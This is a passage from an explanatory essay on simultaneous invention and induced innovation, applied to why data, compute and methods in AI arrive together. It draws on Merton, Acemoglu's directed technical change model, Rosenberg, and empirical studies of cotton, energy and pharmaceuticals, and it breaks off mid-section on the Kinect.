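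Clancy gives two reasons for caution. First, the annual chance of finding an idea may not stay constant. It could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall if researchers move on to other topics. Second, the chance differs between ideas. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the probability that it remains unfound for 20 years is only 12%.

There is good evidence that important ideas attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would get, using only information that scientists had before they began. Proteins with more predicted citations drew more teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that were multiples averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

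Differences in how many successful attempts problems attract can reconcile Merton's long list with Hill and Stein's low rate. Suppose an obscure problem has an average of 0.05 successful attempts and a famous one has an average of 3. If someone solves the problem, the chance that someone else solves it too is 2.5% for the obscure one and 84% for the famous one. Historians who compile lists of great discoveries draw mostly from the famous kind. Clancy points out that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

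Wars provide a partial test of whether most discoveries are inevitable, since they cut scientists off from each other's results. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that after the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from the opposing side fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If most discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept finding much the same things.

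Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Borjas and Doran quote Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. These cases show that separated communities choose different problems, but not that one would have failed at the problems the other solved. Clancy notes that the end of the separation doesn't seem to have transformed the quality of mathematics. Perhaps the most important results had crossed the border anyway, or both sides had found them.

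### One invention twice, or several inventions at once

Evidence about multiples, in which the same invention is made twice, applies only indirectly to AI convergences, in which different inventions become available together.

An input's date of arrival depends on when its prerequisites were in place and how long it then took someone to produce it. Simultaneous inventions are evidence about that wait. If one team has a 10% chance of success each year, the average wait is about ten years. With twenty such teams, it is about six months, and two of them may well finish close together.

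Suppose that the prerequisites for a method were in place in year 0, those for a dataset in year 20 and those for suitable hardware in year 25, and that twenty teams started work on each input as soon as it became possible. Each input would arrive within months of its earliest feasible date, and several teams would probably produce it independently. The three inputs would still be spread over 25 years, because having more inventors shortens the delay after an input becomes possible but doesn't make the inputs become possible at the same time. So even if every input to a breakthrough was inevitable, their arriving together could still be luck.

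The timetables might be linked in two ways. The inputs could share a prerequisite, as when cheap computers make it practical both to collect millions of images and to train a program on them. Or one input could draw attention to another, which is Merton's second condition. Inducement would act in this second way, because cheap hardware gives more people a reason to look for methods that exploit it, and so they find those methods sooner. More of those methods should also be multiples. But a funding boom would also produce more multiples by paying for more researchers, so a rise in multiples wouldn't show whether inducement or funding had caused it.

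The counts also don't cover all three inputs. Hagstrom, Bikard and the others counted papers, proteins, words and patents, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count of datasets. Duplicates may well be rarer among datasets, because a large one is expensive to collect and anyone who hears that one is coming has good reason to wait for it.

### AI methods found more than once

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is the best-known case of multiple independent invention in AI. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed, so that a program can adjust them all. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed a version in a 1974 doctoral thesis. In 1985 and 1986, David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the team of David Rumelhart,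 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams each presented it as a way to train networks. Rumelhart's team acknowledged that Parker had independently reached a similar method.

The gap between 1970 and 1985 fits Merton's account. The mathematics was available throughout, but few people tried to train networks with many layers until interest revived in the 1980s. Then several people found backpropagation within about a year. None of this made the data or hardware arrive sooner, and AlexNet, which used backpropagation, came 26 years after the 1986 paper.

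The case for independence is strongest for the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and to generate new examples from such numbers. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper in December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted theirs in January 2014, less than a month later. In their paper, Kingma and Welling describe the other team's work as independent of their own, and inventors have little reason to say this about a rival unless they believe it.

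Flow matching is a less clear case. It trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data by predicting which direction to move at each point. Three teams, led by Xingchao Liu, Michael Albergo and Yaron Lipman, posted closely related methods within about a month in autumn 2022. Lipman's team described the other two papers as concurrent. The methods differ in their mathematics and aims, so whether they count as one discovery depends on how broadly one defines it. All three drew on recent work on diffusion models, which also generate data from noise. The data and hardware for such models were already in use, so the shared input that explains why the methods appeared together was an earlier method.

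Selection also partly explains short gaps like these. Once a paper is online, anyone who would have had the same idea six months later reads it and does something else, so the multiples we see are the ones that happened to be close together. Knowing that an approach works can speed up rivals even when its details are secret, so the reasoning models that several laboratories released after OpenAI's first one are not independent inventions in Merton's sense.

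A systematic search found very few simultaneous discoveries in AI. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Following Kim and colleagues, Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year, with no author in common, whose influence on later papers was nearly identical. The first pass produced 483,809 pairs, mostly because papers with few citations are easy to mistake for one another. Requiring each paper to have at least three citations and a recognizable topic left 162 pairs, and in only four of these were both papers on the same topic.

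Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, and offers three possible reasons. Preprints spread ideas before conference deadlines, so a would-be parallel discovery becomes a follow-up. Topics also change so quickly that one version of an idea may already have won by the time both papers reach a conference. And papers often look alike because they target the same benchmark, which reflects a shared predecessor rather than independent discovery.

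But the count is probably too low. Huang's final check rejects any pair in which one paper cites the other, and AI researchers routinely add citations to rival preprints. The three flow-matching papers all appeared at ICLR in 2023, but Lipman's team cited the other two, so their paper could not pass as a pair with either one. The one same-topic pair that Huang confirmed doesn't look much like a multiple. One paper is about the measurements a robot needs to fit objects together, and the other presents a benchmark for safe manipulation with robotic hands.

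Independence is even harder to establish when an AI system helped with the work, which complicates the 2026 disputes over credit for AI-assisted results. Outsiders have no way to check what information reached a company's model that is comparable to how historians can use letters and notebooks to decide whether Leibniz had read Newton.

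## How economics explains the direction of invention

Inducement can only work if the supply of one input changes what people try to invent. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that a change in the relative prices of factors of production, such as labour and machinery, is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". Inventors look for ways to use less of whatever has become more expensive. Capital had grown faster than the labour force in Europe for several centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, and Hicks thought this was why most inventions saved labour. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, traces the modern theory back to this passage.

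W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that Hicks had given no reason for inventors to behave this way. A firm wants to lower its total costs, so even when wages rise, saving $5 of machinery is worth as much to it as saving $5 of labour. Rosenberg, who quotes the objection, reports that leading theorists of the 1960s agreed with Salter. Some went further and denied that labour could be "dear" at all in a competitive market. In such a market, a firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much as he or she costs, and buys machines on the same principle, so an extra dollar spent on either brings in the same amount.

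Hicks had also conflated invention with substitution. A firm that responds to higher wages by buying more of an existing machine has not invented anything. Similarly, a laboratory that trains an old program on more images because images have become cheap is only substituting, so its purchases are not evidence of induced innovation.

In the 1960s Charles Kennedy and others tried to defend the theory by assuming that firms choose from a limited set of improvements, in which faster progress with one factor means slower progress with the other. Suppose a firm can make its labour 4% more productive and its capital 1% more productive, or its labour 2% and its capital 3.5%. If labour accounts for 70% of costs, the first option cuts total costs by 3.1% and the second by 2.45%. If labour accounts for only 30%, the figures are 1.9% and 3.05%, and the firm should choose the second, capital-saving option.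 So firms do have a reason to care which factor they save, because a given percentage improvement saves more money when the factor makes up a larger share of costs.

But Kennedy's firms choose whatever cuts costs fastest at the moment, and Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus both pointed out that this was hard to justify, since a sensible firm would maximize its profits over time. The model fails under that assumption, however, because doubling a firm's workers and machines doubles its output, and doubling their productivity as well quadruples it. With returns like these, a firm in a perfectly competitive market would want to grow without limit. Economists had no good way around this problem until around 1990, when they learned to model monopoly within a growing economy.

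### Inventors compare profits

Acemoglu's 1998 solution was to separate inventors from the firms that use their inventions. The firms buy machines from inventors, each of whom holds a permanent patent on one kind of machine. Even if the firms don't care which costs they cut, as Salter supposed, the inventors care which kind of machine they invent, because one kind may sell for more or have more buyers than another.

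*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) describes two forces that affect which technologies inventors develop. The price effect favours technologies that use scarce factors. Goods that depend on a scarce factor are expensive, so a machine that helps make them is worth more. The market-size effect favours technologies that use abundant factors, because a machine that a million workers can use will sell more copies than one that only a thousand can use.

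Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the result step by step. The economy has two factors, H (skilled workers) and L (unskilled workers), and each makes its own kind of good with its own kinds of machine. The value of a new H machine, relative to a new L machine, is

V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

Here p_H and p_L are the prices of the two goods, and β is the share of each good's revenue that goes to its workers. The price term is the price effect, and H/L is the market-size effect. If skilled workers become more plentiful, H/L rises, but they also produce more of their good, which lowers its price. Which effect is larger depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the factors. When σ is above 1, a small fall in price is enough to sell the extra output, so the market-size effect outweighs the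 price effect. When σ is below 1, the price falls so far that inventors earn more from technologies for the other workers.

In the long run, a dollar of research must earn the same on both sides, or inventors would move. This condition fixes the balance of technologies:

(N_H / N_L)* = η^σ γ^ε (H / L)^(σ−1)

The symbols have these meanings:

- N_H and N_L are the numbers of kinds of machine that exist for each factor, and the asterisk marks the ratio at which they settle.
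- H and L are the supplies of the two factors.
- η (eta) is the number of new H machines that a dollar of research yields, divided by the number of new L machines it yields.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of the H good in the economy's final output, divided by the weight of the L good.
- ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two factors. It equals 1 + (ε − 1)β, so σ and ε are always on the same side of 1.

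If only factor supplies change, only the last term changes. Its exponent, σ − 1, is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when σ is below 1.

### A hundredfold rise in compute

Acemoglu built the model for skilled and unskilled workers, and applying it to AI is only an illustration. Let compute (C) take the place of H and data (D) the place of L. N_C then stands for methods that get more out of each unit of compute, such as faster training code. N_D stands for methods that get more out of each example, such as flipping and cropping an image so that it can serve as several. The formula becomes

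(N_C / N_D)* = η^σ γ^ε (C / D)^(σ−1)

Suppose compute grows 100-fold relative to data while η and γ stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the last term is 100^(−0.5), or one tenth, so invention shifts tenfold toward using data more efficiently. If σ is 2, the last term is 100^1, so invention shifts 100-fold toward compute. The table splits each shift into the two effects.

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Payoff to a compute method, relative to a data method | Long-run ratio of compute methods to data methods |
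|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Divides by 10,000 | Multiplies by 100 | Falls 100-fold | Falls 10-fold |
| 1 | Divides by 100 | Multiplies by 100 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | Divides by 10 | Multiplies by 100 | Rises 10-fold | Rises 100-fold |

The last two columns differ because each new method lowers the payoff to the next one of its kind. The payoff falls quickly at σ = 0.5, where a tenfold shift cancels a hundredfold difference in payoffs. It falls slowly at σ = 2, so inventors have to shift much further before the two payoffs are equal again.

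A rise in compute can therefore push invention in opposite directions depending on σ, so estimates of σ for AI research matter. If methods, data and hardware are complements, with σ below 1, the top row applies. Cheap compute then has the same effect on invention as scarce data, because data becomes the bottleneck as soon as compute outgrows it.

The illustration assumes that inventors earn patent profits, but many people who invent AI methods publish them and may gain citations, jobs or a lead over rival laboratories instead. The model also takes the supplies of both factors as given, but data isn't in fixed supply. Someone who sees a shortage of it may collect more instead of inventing a method that needs less. The same incentive would apply, since a large new dataset is worth more when data is the bottleneck.

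### Why the abundant input gains in either case

Acemoglu proves that induced technology in this model always favours the factor that has become more abundant, whatever the value of σ. This holds even at σ = 0.5, where invention seems to move away from compute. The proof depends on the difference between making a factor go further and making it more valuable. When data is the bottleneck, an extra processor adds little because there isn't enough data for it to work on. A method that makes data go further makes that processor more useful, so it can raise the value of compute by more than it raises the value of data.

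The numbers from the illustration show how large this effect is. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in compute initially cuts the value of an extra unit of compute, relative to an extra unit of data, by a factor of 10,000. Once the new data methods exist, the cut is only 1,000-fold. At σ = 2, the initial cut is tenfold, and the new compute methods reverse it completely. Invention has made compute ten times more valuable in both cases, though it did so by improving opposite sides. In general, induced invention multiplies the relative value of the abundant factor by

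(the rise in H/L)^((σ−1)²/σ)

Since a square can't be negative, this is never less than 1. Acemoglu calls the result weak bias. In the strong version, which holds for σ above 2, induced invention more than makes up for the initial fall, so the abundant factor ends up more valuable, relative to the scarce one, than it was before it became abundant.

Whether invention always favors the abundant factor depends on what kinds of invention are possible. *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (Acemoglu 2007) shows that the result about relative values holds when every invention makes one factor go further, but not when the menu of technologies is wider. Under mild assumptions, a weaker result still holds for the wider menu: invention raises the abundant factor's own marginal product (the output that one more unit of it adds) at given proportions of the factors. AI may well need the wider menu, because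 a new neural network design can change how well compute substitutes for data, rather than just making one of them go further.

Technology also takes time to respond. Acemoglu uses this delay to interpret the fall in college graduates' earnings advantage in the 1970s and its rise in the 1980s. A rapid increase in the number of graduates would first reduce their advantage, while technology stayed the same. The advantage would recover later, as inventors produced more technology for graduates to use. But most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers are between 1.4 and 2, so the model predicts only a partial recovery. To explain the size of the rise in the 1980s, Acemoglu would need another source of technology that favoured graduates.

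### Why research all goes to one side

In the model, while the economy is moving to its new balance, all research spending goes to the side that is below its long-run share. This is because a dollar buys the same number of new methods no matter how many people are already working on them. If data methods earn more per research dollar than compute methods, nobody has a reason to fund compute methods. Each new data method lowers the payoff to the next, until data and compute methods earn the same per research dollar and work on both resumes.

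The lagging side can be the one that works with the plentiful input. At σ = 2, a rise in compute leaves compute methods far below their new long-run share, so they get all the research.

The length of this one-sided period depends on how fast the lagging side can improve. If nobody worked on compute methods, the tenfold shift at σ = 0.5 would take 3.3 years if the stock of data methods doubled every year, and nearly 17 years if it doubled every five. In practice, researchers would divide their efforts more evenly than the model implies, because the easiest ideas run out and people can't all retrain at once. They should still tend to concentrate on whatever is furthest behind, which would bring complementary inputs back toward balance after one had gotten far ahead.

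Acemoglu also considers what happens when discoveries build on earlier ones. A parameter δ (delta), here between 0 and 1, measures how much each side builds on its own past work rather than the other's. The exponent on H/L becomes (σ − 1)/(1 − δσ). With σ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the exponent is −1, so a hundredfold rise in compute shifts invention a hundredfold toward data instead of tenfold. The improved methods would then exactly offset the shortage of data.

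If σ is greater than 1/δ, the balance is unstable, and research can end up permanently on the side that starts far enough ahead. Acemoglu's example is energy. Fossil fuels and renewables are close substitutes, and advances in coal technology do little to improve solar panels, so without government intervention inventors keep improving fossil fuels, which had the head start. Research on complements can't get stuck like this, because their σ is below 1 and 1/δ is at least 1.

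This supports inducement as an explanation of AI's convergences, if the inputs are complements. But the model produces a smooth flow of small inventions, so it can explain why more people would work on data after compute became cheap, but not why a particular dataset appeared when it did rather than ten years later.

### Imbalances that people can see

Rosenberg complained that economic accounts of invention left its "sequence and timing" largely unexplained. Most firms need results fairly soon and have to start from the equipment they already own, so their engineers work on whatever is visibly holding that equipment back. Rosenberg called these attention-grabbing problems "focusing devices" in the title of his article.

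The best example is high-speed steel, an alloy for cutting metal that Frederick W. Taylor and his associates developed and exhibited in Paris in 1900. Older tool steels kept their hardness only up to 350°F, while the new alloy softened little at 1,100°F. Lathes with Taylor's tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from at most 18 to 22 with the old tools.

Existing lathes could not take advantage of this because their frames were too weak for the strain and their other parts couldn't run fast enough. Over the next decade engineers redesigned nearly everything except the cutting tool, adding heavier beds, stronger feed mechanisms and wider drive belts. Inducement predicts both this order of events and the engineers' motive, which was specifically to exploit the new steel.

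They also did more than the steel required. They replaced primitive belts and pulleys with gears, so an operator could change the cutting speed by shifting a lever. Rosenberg notes that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it. A response can overshoot, so the part that lagged gets ahead and creates the opposite imbalance. In milling machines, for instance, the cutters had become weaker than the machines that drove them. The Cincinnati Milling Machine Company responded with a new cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

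Visible imbalances can also send people looking for old inventions. During the bicycle craze of the 1890s, manufacturers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a fast forming tool, but their drills could not hollow out the inside at the same speed. They solved the problem with a drill that had a channel to carry oil to its cutting edge. Gunmakers already used such drills to bore barrels, and the forming tool had been used to shape the caps of salt and pepper boxes. Both tools were already available, but nobody combined them until the bottleneck induced manufacturers to do so. When the missing part already exists in another trade, the response to a bottleneck can be much faster than invention from scratch.

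Sometimes even new work starts quickly. Henry Bessemer designed a powerful gun during the Crimean War and tested it in France in December 1854. He concluded that ordinary cast iron could not safely withstand the strain, and less than three weeks later he applied for a patent on an improved way of making iron and steel. His search for a better gun metal led to the Bessemer process for making steel. This account comes from his autobiography.

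Rosenberg's other focusing devices include strikes and sudden shortages. In 1825, Manchester cotton manufacturers whose skilled spinners were on strike appealed to the engineer Richard Roberts, who invented a spinning machine, the self-acting mule, to do the spinners' work. William Fairbairn devised a riveting machine during a boilermakers' strike. By his account, two men and a boy could use it to fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. These cases suggest an answer to Salter that doesn't depend on the level of wages. Firms may have preferred saving a dollar of labour to saving a dollar of machinery because workers could strike.

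When war cut off a material, inventors knew that a large market for a substitute already existed. Germany perfected a way to make nitrogen compounds from the air after a British blockade stopped its imports of Chilean nitrates in the First World War. Rosenberg suspected that such threats focus people's attention better than opportunities do. If so, a shortage of one AI input might prompt a faster response than an abundance of another, although in Acemoglu's model only the ratio of the two inputs matters.

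Rosenberg admitted that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". These examples come from a search for cases in which a problem led to an invention, and problems that led nowhere are less likely to appear in a history of machine tools. The examples do establish that the mechanism exists and can act within a few years, but how often and how strongly invention responds to prices has to be measured.

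### When each side waits for the other

In Rosenberg's machine shops, the people who noticed a bottleneck could often fix it themselves. The people who improve a technology such as the computer chip may work in different industries from the people who find uses for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, model how the two groups affect each other. They define a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes research in those industries more productive as it improves. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors.

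Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Much of the benefit came from changes to the factories. A steam engine drove machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand close to it. Small electric motors let engineers put each machine wherever the work required. Cheap electricity made it worthwhile to redesign factories, and the better factories increased demand for motors.

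Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one core industry, such as chipmaking, and many application industries that use its product. Each application industry spends on research until another dollar would bring in only a dollar. Better chips raise the return on that research, so the industry does more of it. Its products then improve and it buys more chips, which gives the chipmaker a reason to improve them again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this a "dual inducement mechanism". Unlike in Hicks's theory, no single input prompts invention, because progress on each side encourages progress on the other.

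The size of the joint advance depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose that a one-unit improvement on either side leads to half a unit of improvement on the other. A one-unit advance in chips then leads to half a unit in applications, a further quarter unit in chips, and so on. In total, chips improve by 1.33 units and applications by 0.67. If the response is nine tenths of a unit instead, the same initial advance improves chips by 5.3 units and applications by 4.7. With strong enough complementarity, a modest discovery on either side can start a large joint advance, and someone looking back would see both sides improving together.

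The same feedback can also hold both sides back. If the chipmaker expects little demand, it improves its chips slowly, which gives the application industries little reason to do research, and demand stays low. The model typically has more than one equilibrium, including a low one and a high one. In each, every firm is doing the best it can given what the others do, so an industry could stay at the low level for years even though everyone in it would be better off at the high one.

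Even the best market outcome involves less innovation than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Application firms get part of the benefit of a better chip, and the chipmaker gets part of the benefit of a better application, so neither side counts the full value of its own research. No single chip price can fix this. Selling chips at the cost of making them would give application firms the right incentive but leave the chipmaker nothing to pay for research, while a higher price would fund the chipmaker but discourage application firms.

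The application industries also depend on one another. A better chip for one industry is usually a better chip for the rest, so each industry gains when the others buy more chips and pay for more research. A single large buyer can therefore start this process. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what manufacturers could yet make. The Bell telephone companies and IBM also contributed directly to fundamental advances. By the definitions used earlier, military spending that begins for military reasons is an outside force, while the improvements that chipmakers and their customers then prompt each other to make are inducement. A boom and inducement may be successive stages of the same episode, which makes them harder to tell apart by looking at funding.

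In a version of the model where the two sides take turns, both innovate more if each can predict what the other will do next. Makers of personal computers knew in 1991 that Intel's next processor was due in late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the current one. That let them do part of their design work before they had the chip. Intel made some other computer parts at no profit, partly to learn what its processors would need to do.

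One test for inducement is whether the response comes some time after the input that prompted it. Good forecasts weaken this test, because people who expect an input can start early and may have the response ready when the input arrives, or before. For example, someone might collect a dataset too large for any existing computer because they expect a computer that can handle it. The dataset would come first, even though the expected computer was the reason for it. The price of computing has fallen so predictably that a historian relying on dates alone could easily mistake which input prompted the other.

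Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, add that the benefits may be slow to appear. In their model, each new general-purpose technology prompts people to invest in complementary inputs, but it affects the economy only after enough of those inputs exist. Until then, output grows slowly or even falls, and real growth begins afterward. A sudden jump in performance could therefore follow a long period of induced work that produced few visible gains at the time.

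### What demand cannot do

All of these theories explain why people would want an invention, but demand alone doesn't make it possible, as the search for longitude at sea showed. Jacob Schmookler had argued in 1966 that, given the state of science, inventors could supply inventions equally cheaply in every industry, so demand would determine where inventions appeared. Rosenberg replied in his 1974 essay *Science, invention, and economic growth* that some branches of science are far more advanced than others, so at any given time some inventions are much harder than others or impossible.

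Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a series of studies that had concluded that demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and found the evidence seriously flawed. Several studies had defined "demand" so broadly that it covered almost any influence, including some on the supply side. Others looked only at successful innovations, which must have met some demand to succeed. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient, and that the state of knowledge matters as much.

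Claims about AI can easily repeat these mistakes. Every famous convergence used a dataset that turned out to be useful, so someone can always say that the field "needed" it, but that doesn't show that the need produced the dataset. A better test would include needs that researchers recognized at the time but failed to meet, and would measure how long those needs went unmet.

In 1973 Nordhaus made the related criticism that theories of induced innovation took the existing stock of knowledge as given, so they could not fully explain the path that technology followed. Acemoglu's later model lets knowledge accumulate, but it still assumes that research spending reliably produces inventions at a rate set by η_H and η_L, the yields whose ratio is η. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in compute shifts invention tenfold toward data. But if data methods also become 100 times harder to invent relative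 to compute methods over the same period, η rises 100-fold, η^0.5 rises tenfold, and the shift disappears. If data methods are not yet possible, no amount of research spending will produce them.

Nineteenth-century farmers had problems as pressing as those in machine shops, but Rosenberg thinks visible bottlenecks did much less to drive invention in farming. Farmers were rarely trained to solve the problems they saw, and many solutions had to wait for genetics and soil chemistry to develop.

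Some imbalances never get corrected. In the sixteenth century, firearms improved until only very heavy armour could stop a bullet, and armourers had a strong incentive to find something better. The suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, most infantrymen had given up armour and wore leather jerkins.

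## How strongly and how fast invention responds in practice

To measure how strongly inventors respond to prices and demand, economists need a change in either that was unrelated to the state of the technology. They also need to count inventions before and after the change, including in fields it didn't affect.

In explaining why the inputs to AI breakthroughs arrive together, how fast invention responds matters even more than how strongly. If an input becomes cheap and people develop its complement within a year or two, the two will seem to have arrived together. If that takes fifteen years, the cheap input may still have induced the invention, but this would not explain why the inputs coincided.

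### Cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 Britain imported 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and a naval blockade soon cut off much of the American supply. British cotton output fell by as much as half. India was the only large alternative, but its cotton was dirty and its small seeds clung to the fibre. The gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian fibres to pieces.

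*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) used this shock to test Acemoglu's model. Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 for preparing and spinning fibre into 22 types of technology. Three types dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: machines that opened and cleaned compressed cotton, the parts of carding machines that removed dirt, and gins. These made up 4–6% of the patents before the war and more than 15% during it. Their share peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867.

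Over the whole war, patents of these three types roughly tripled relative to the other nineteen. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three technologies out of 22, and the actual three stood out from nearly all the other combinations. A shared cause, such as a boom in textile invention, should have increased patents of the other types too, but those did not increase.

The lag depended on how much inventors had to change. Carding patents rose first, because many were for modifications to machines that mills already owned. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, took wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Patents for opening and cleaning machines peaked in 1862–63, and those for gins in 1863–64. Gins often needed an entirely new design, and British firms had little experience making them. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made none before the war, but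 it then went through four designs in about four years.

The new machines appear to have reduced waste. By Hanlon's rough estimate, mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, but only 16–18% by 1866–68.

Prices also changed as the strong version of Acemoglu's result predicts. Indian cotton at first became much cheaper relative to American cotton, but its relative price began to recover in late 1862 and then stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874, even though it was still far more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become relatively plentiful, but they were too minor to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low. However, the recovery in the price of Indian cotton began before gin patents peaked, so the later gins can't explain how it started.

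### Energy prices after 1973

The oil crisis of 1973 began a long rise in energy prices, which peaked in 1981. Inventors responded quickly in some fields. Successful American applications for solar-energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The Arab oil embargo began only in October 1973, so some of that year's increase probably came before it.

The rise in solar patents was exceptional. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, estimated that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased 11 energy technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5%. At that rate, doubling prices would increase the share by only 28%, whereas solar patents had risen 22-fold in three years.

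In Popp's model, inventors forecast energy prices from past prices, giving each year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. This implies that half of the full response comes within about 3.7 years and 90% within about 12 years, with a mean lag of about 4.9 years. Popp's later summary, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), gives nearly the same figures but swaps the labels "mean" and "median". Ley, Stucki and Woerter found an effect of similar size in 18 industrial countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, there were 3.4% more green patents, and the effect grew with the length of the lag.

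Some of the fastest responses may not have been new inventions. In the 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp suggests that some of the first wave came "off the shelf", because inventors already knew how to make these things but had no reason to bring them to market while energy was cheap. Those ideas were inputs waiting to be used, so the price rise affected when people used them more than when they thought of them.

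Energy patenting also peaked before prices began to fall in 1981, in most of the technologies by several years, in the late 1970s. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents, which suggests that those patents were less useful to build on. A burst of induced invention can therefore end while the incentive is still strong.

### From patents to products

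A patented idea may take years to reach customers, or never reach them, so *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) studies products instead. It uses data from Sears catalogues and other sources on the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993.

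They distinguished three ways in which appliances could become more efficient. General progress could make them cheaper both to buy and to run. Progress in a particular direction could reduce the extra cost of making an appliance efficient. Or manufacturers could offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to make, which is substitution rather than invention.

Energy prices had no detectable effect on general progress. Higher prices did make it cheaper to add efficiency to air conditioners, but not to water heaters, and they changed which models manufacturers offered for all three appliances. Overall, higher energy prices explained 27–28% of the gain in air conditioners' efficiency after 1973, and 46% of the much smaller gain in water heaters' efficiency.

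Redesigning a single model took one and a half to two years, and a whole product line took longer, so Newell and colleagues allowed three years for energy prices to affect the technology. The range of models on sale adjusted over about one year for central air conditioners, three for water heaters and five for room air conditioners.

There was little sign that energy prices affected which models of room air conditioners and water heaters were on sale until the government required labels showing how much energy each model used. High energy prices give manufacturers little reason to make a product more efficient if buyers can't tell which models use less energy.

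### Bigger markets for medicines

Medicine provides some of the best evidence for the market-size effect. Between 1986 and 1993, three American policies made it more profitable to develop vaccines against six diseases. In 1986 the government took over most of the liability for injuries from several childhood vaccines, and in 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. From 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, paid for flu vaccination. The policies were meant to get more people to use existing vaccines rather than to encourage new ones.

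Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, compared these six diseases with others that the policies didn't affect. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials, which test vaccines in people. For four of the diseases, the increase began about a year after the relevant policy, which is roughly how long it takes to set up a trial.

But Finkelstein found no increase in animal tests or patent applications, which come earlier in vaccine development. An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, interprets the extra trials as companies commercializing existing technology. The data on the earlier stages are poorer, so Finkelstein could have missed a modest response there. Still, a company can start a trial within a year only if it already has a candidate vaccine to test.

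Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that Chinese companies also started 0.56 more trials per disease per year when insurance covered more new drugs, even though the government had negotiated large price cuts in return.

Completely new drugs take much longer, typically 10–15 years from research to approval. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, measured how companies responded as the American baby-boom generation aged, which shrank the market for drugs used by young people and enlarged the market for drugs used by middle-aged people. A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. This response is less extreme than it looks, because "potential market" here reflects only the number and incomes of likely users. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so new drugs increased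 roughly in proportion to sales.

Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients depended most on the size of the market in the year of approval and five years later. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies had responded to the change in demand 10–20 years before it happened. They could do this because the number of 50-year-olds in fifteen years' time is easy to predict. Slow research can therefore still produce an input just when its complement arrives, if people expected the complement.

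### The Kinect

In AI, the usual story is that hardware became cheap and researchers found uses for it. The closest parallel economists have studied is the Kinect, a $150 accessory for Microsoft's Xbox game console. It tracked players' movements with a camera and a depth sensor, so they could play without a controller. Researchers had been paying thousands of dollars for comparable equipment. Within a week of the Kinect's release in November 2010, a programmer, Héctor Martín, had published code that let anyone connect it to an ordinary computer.

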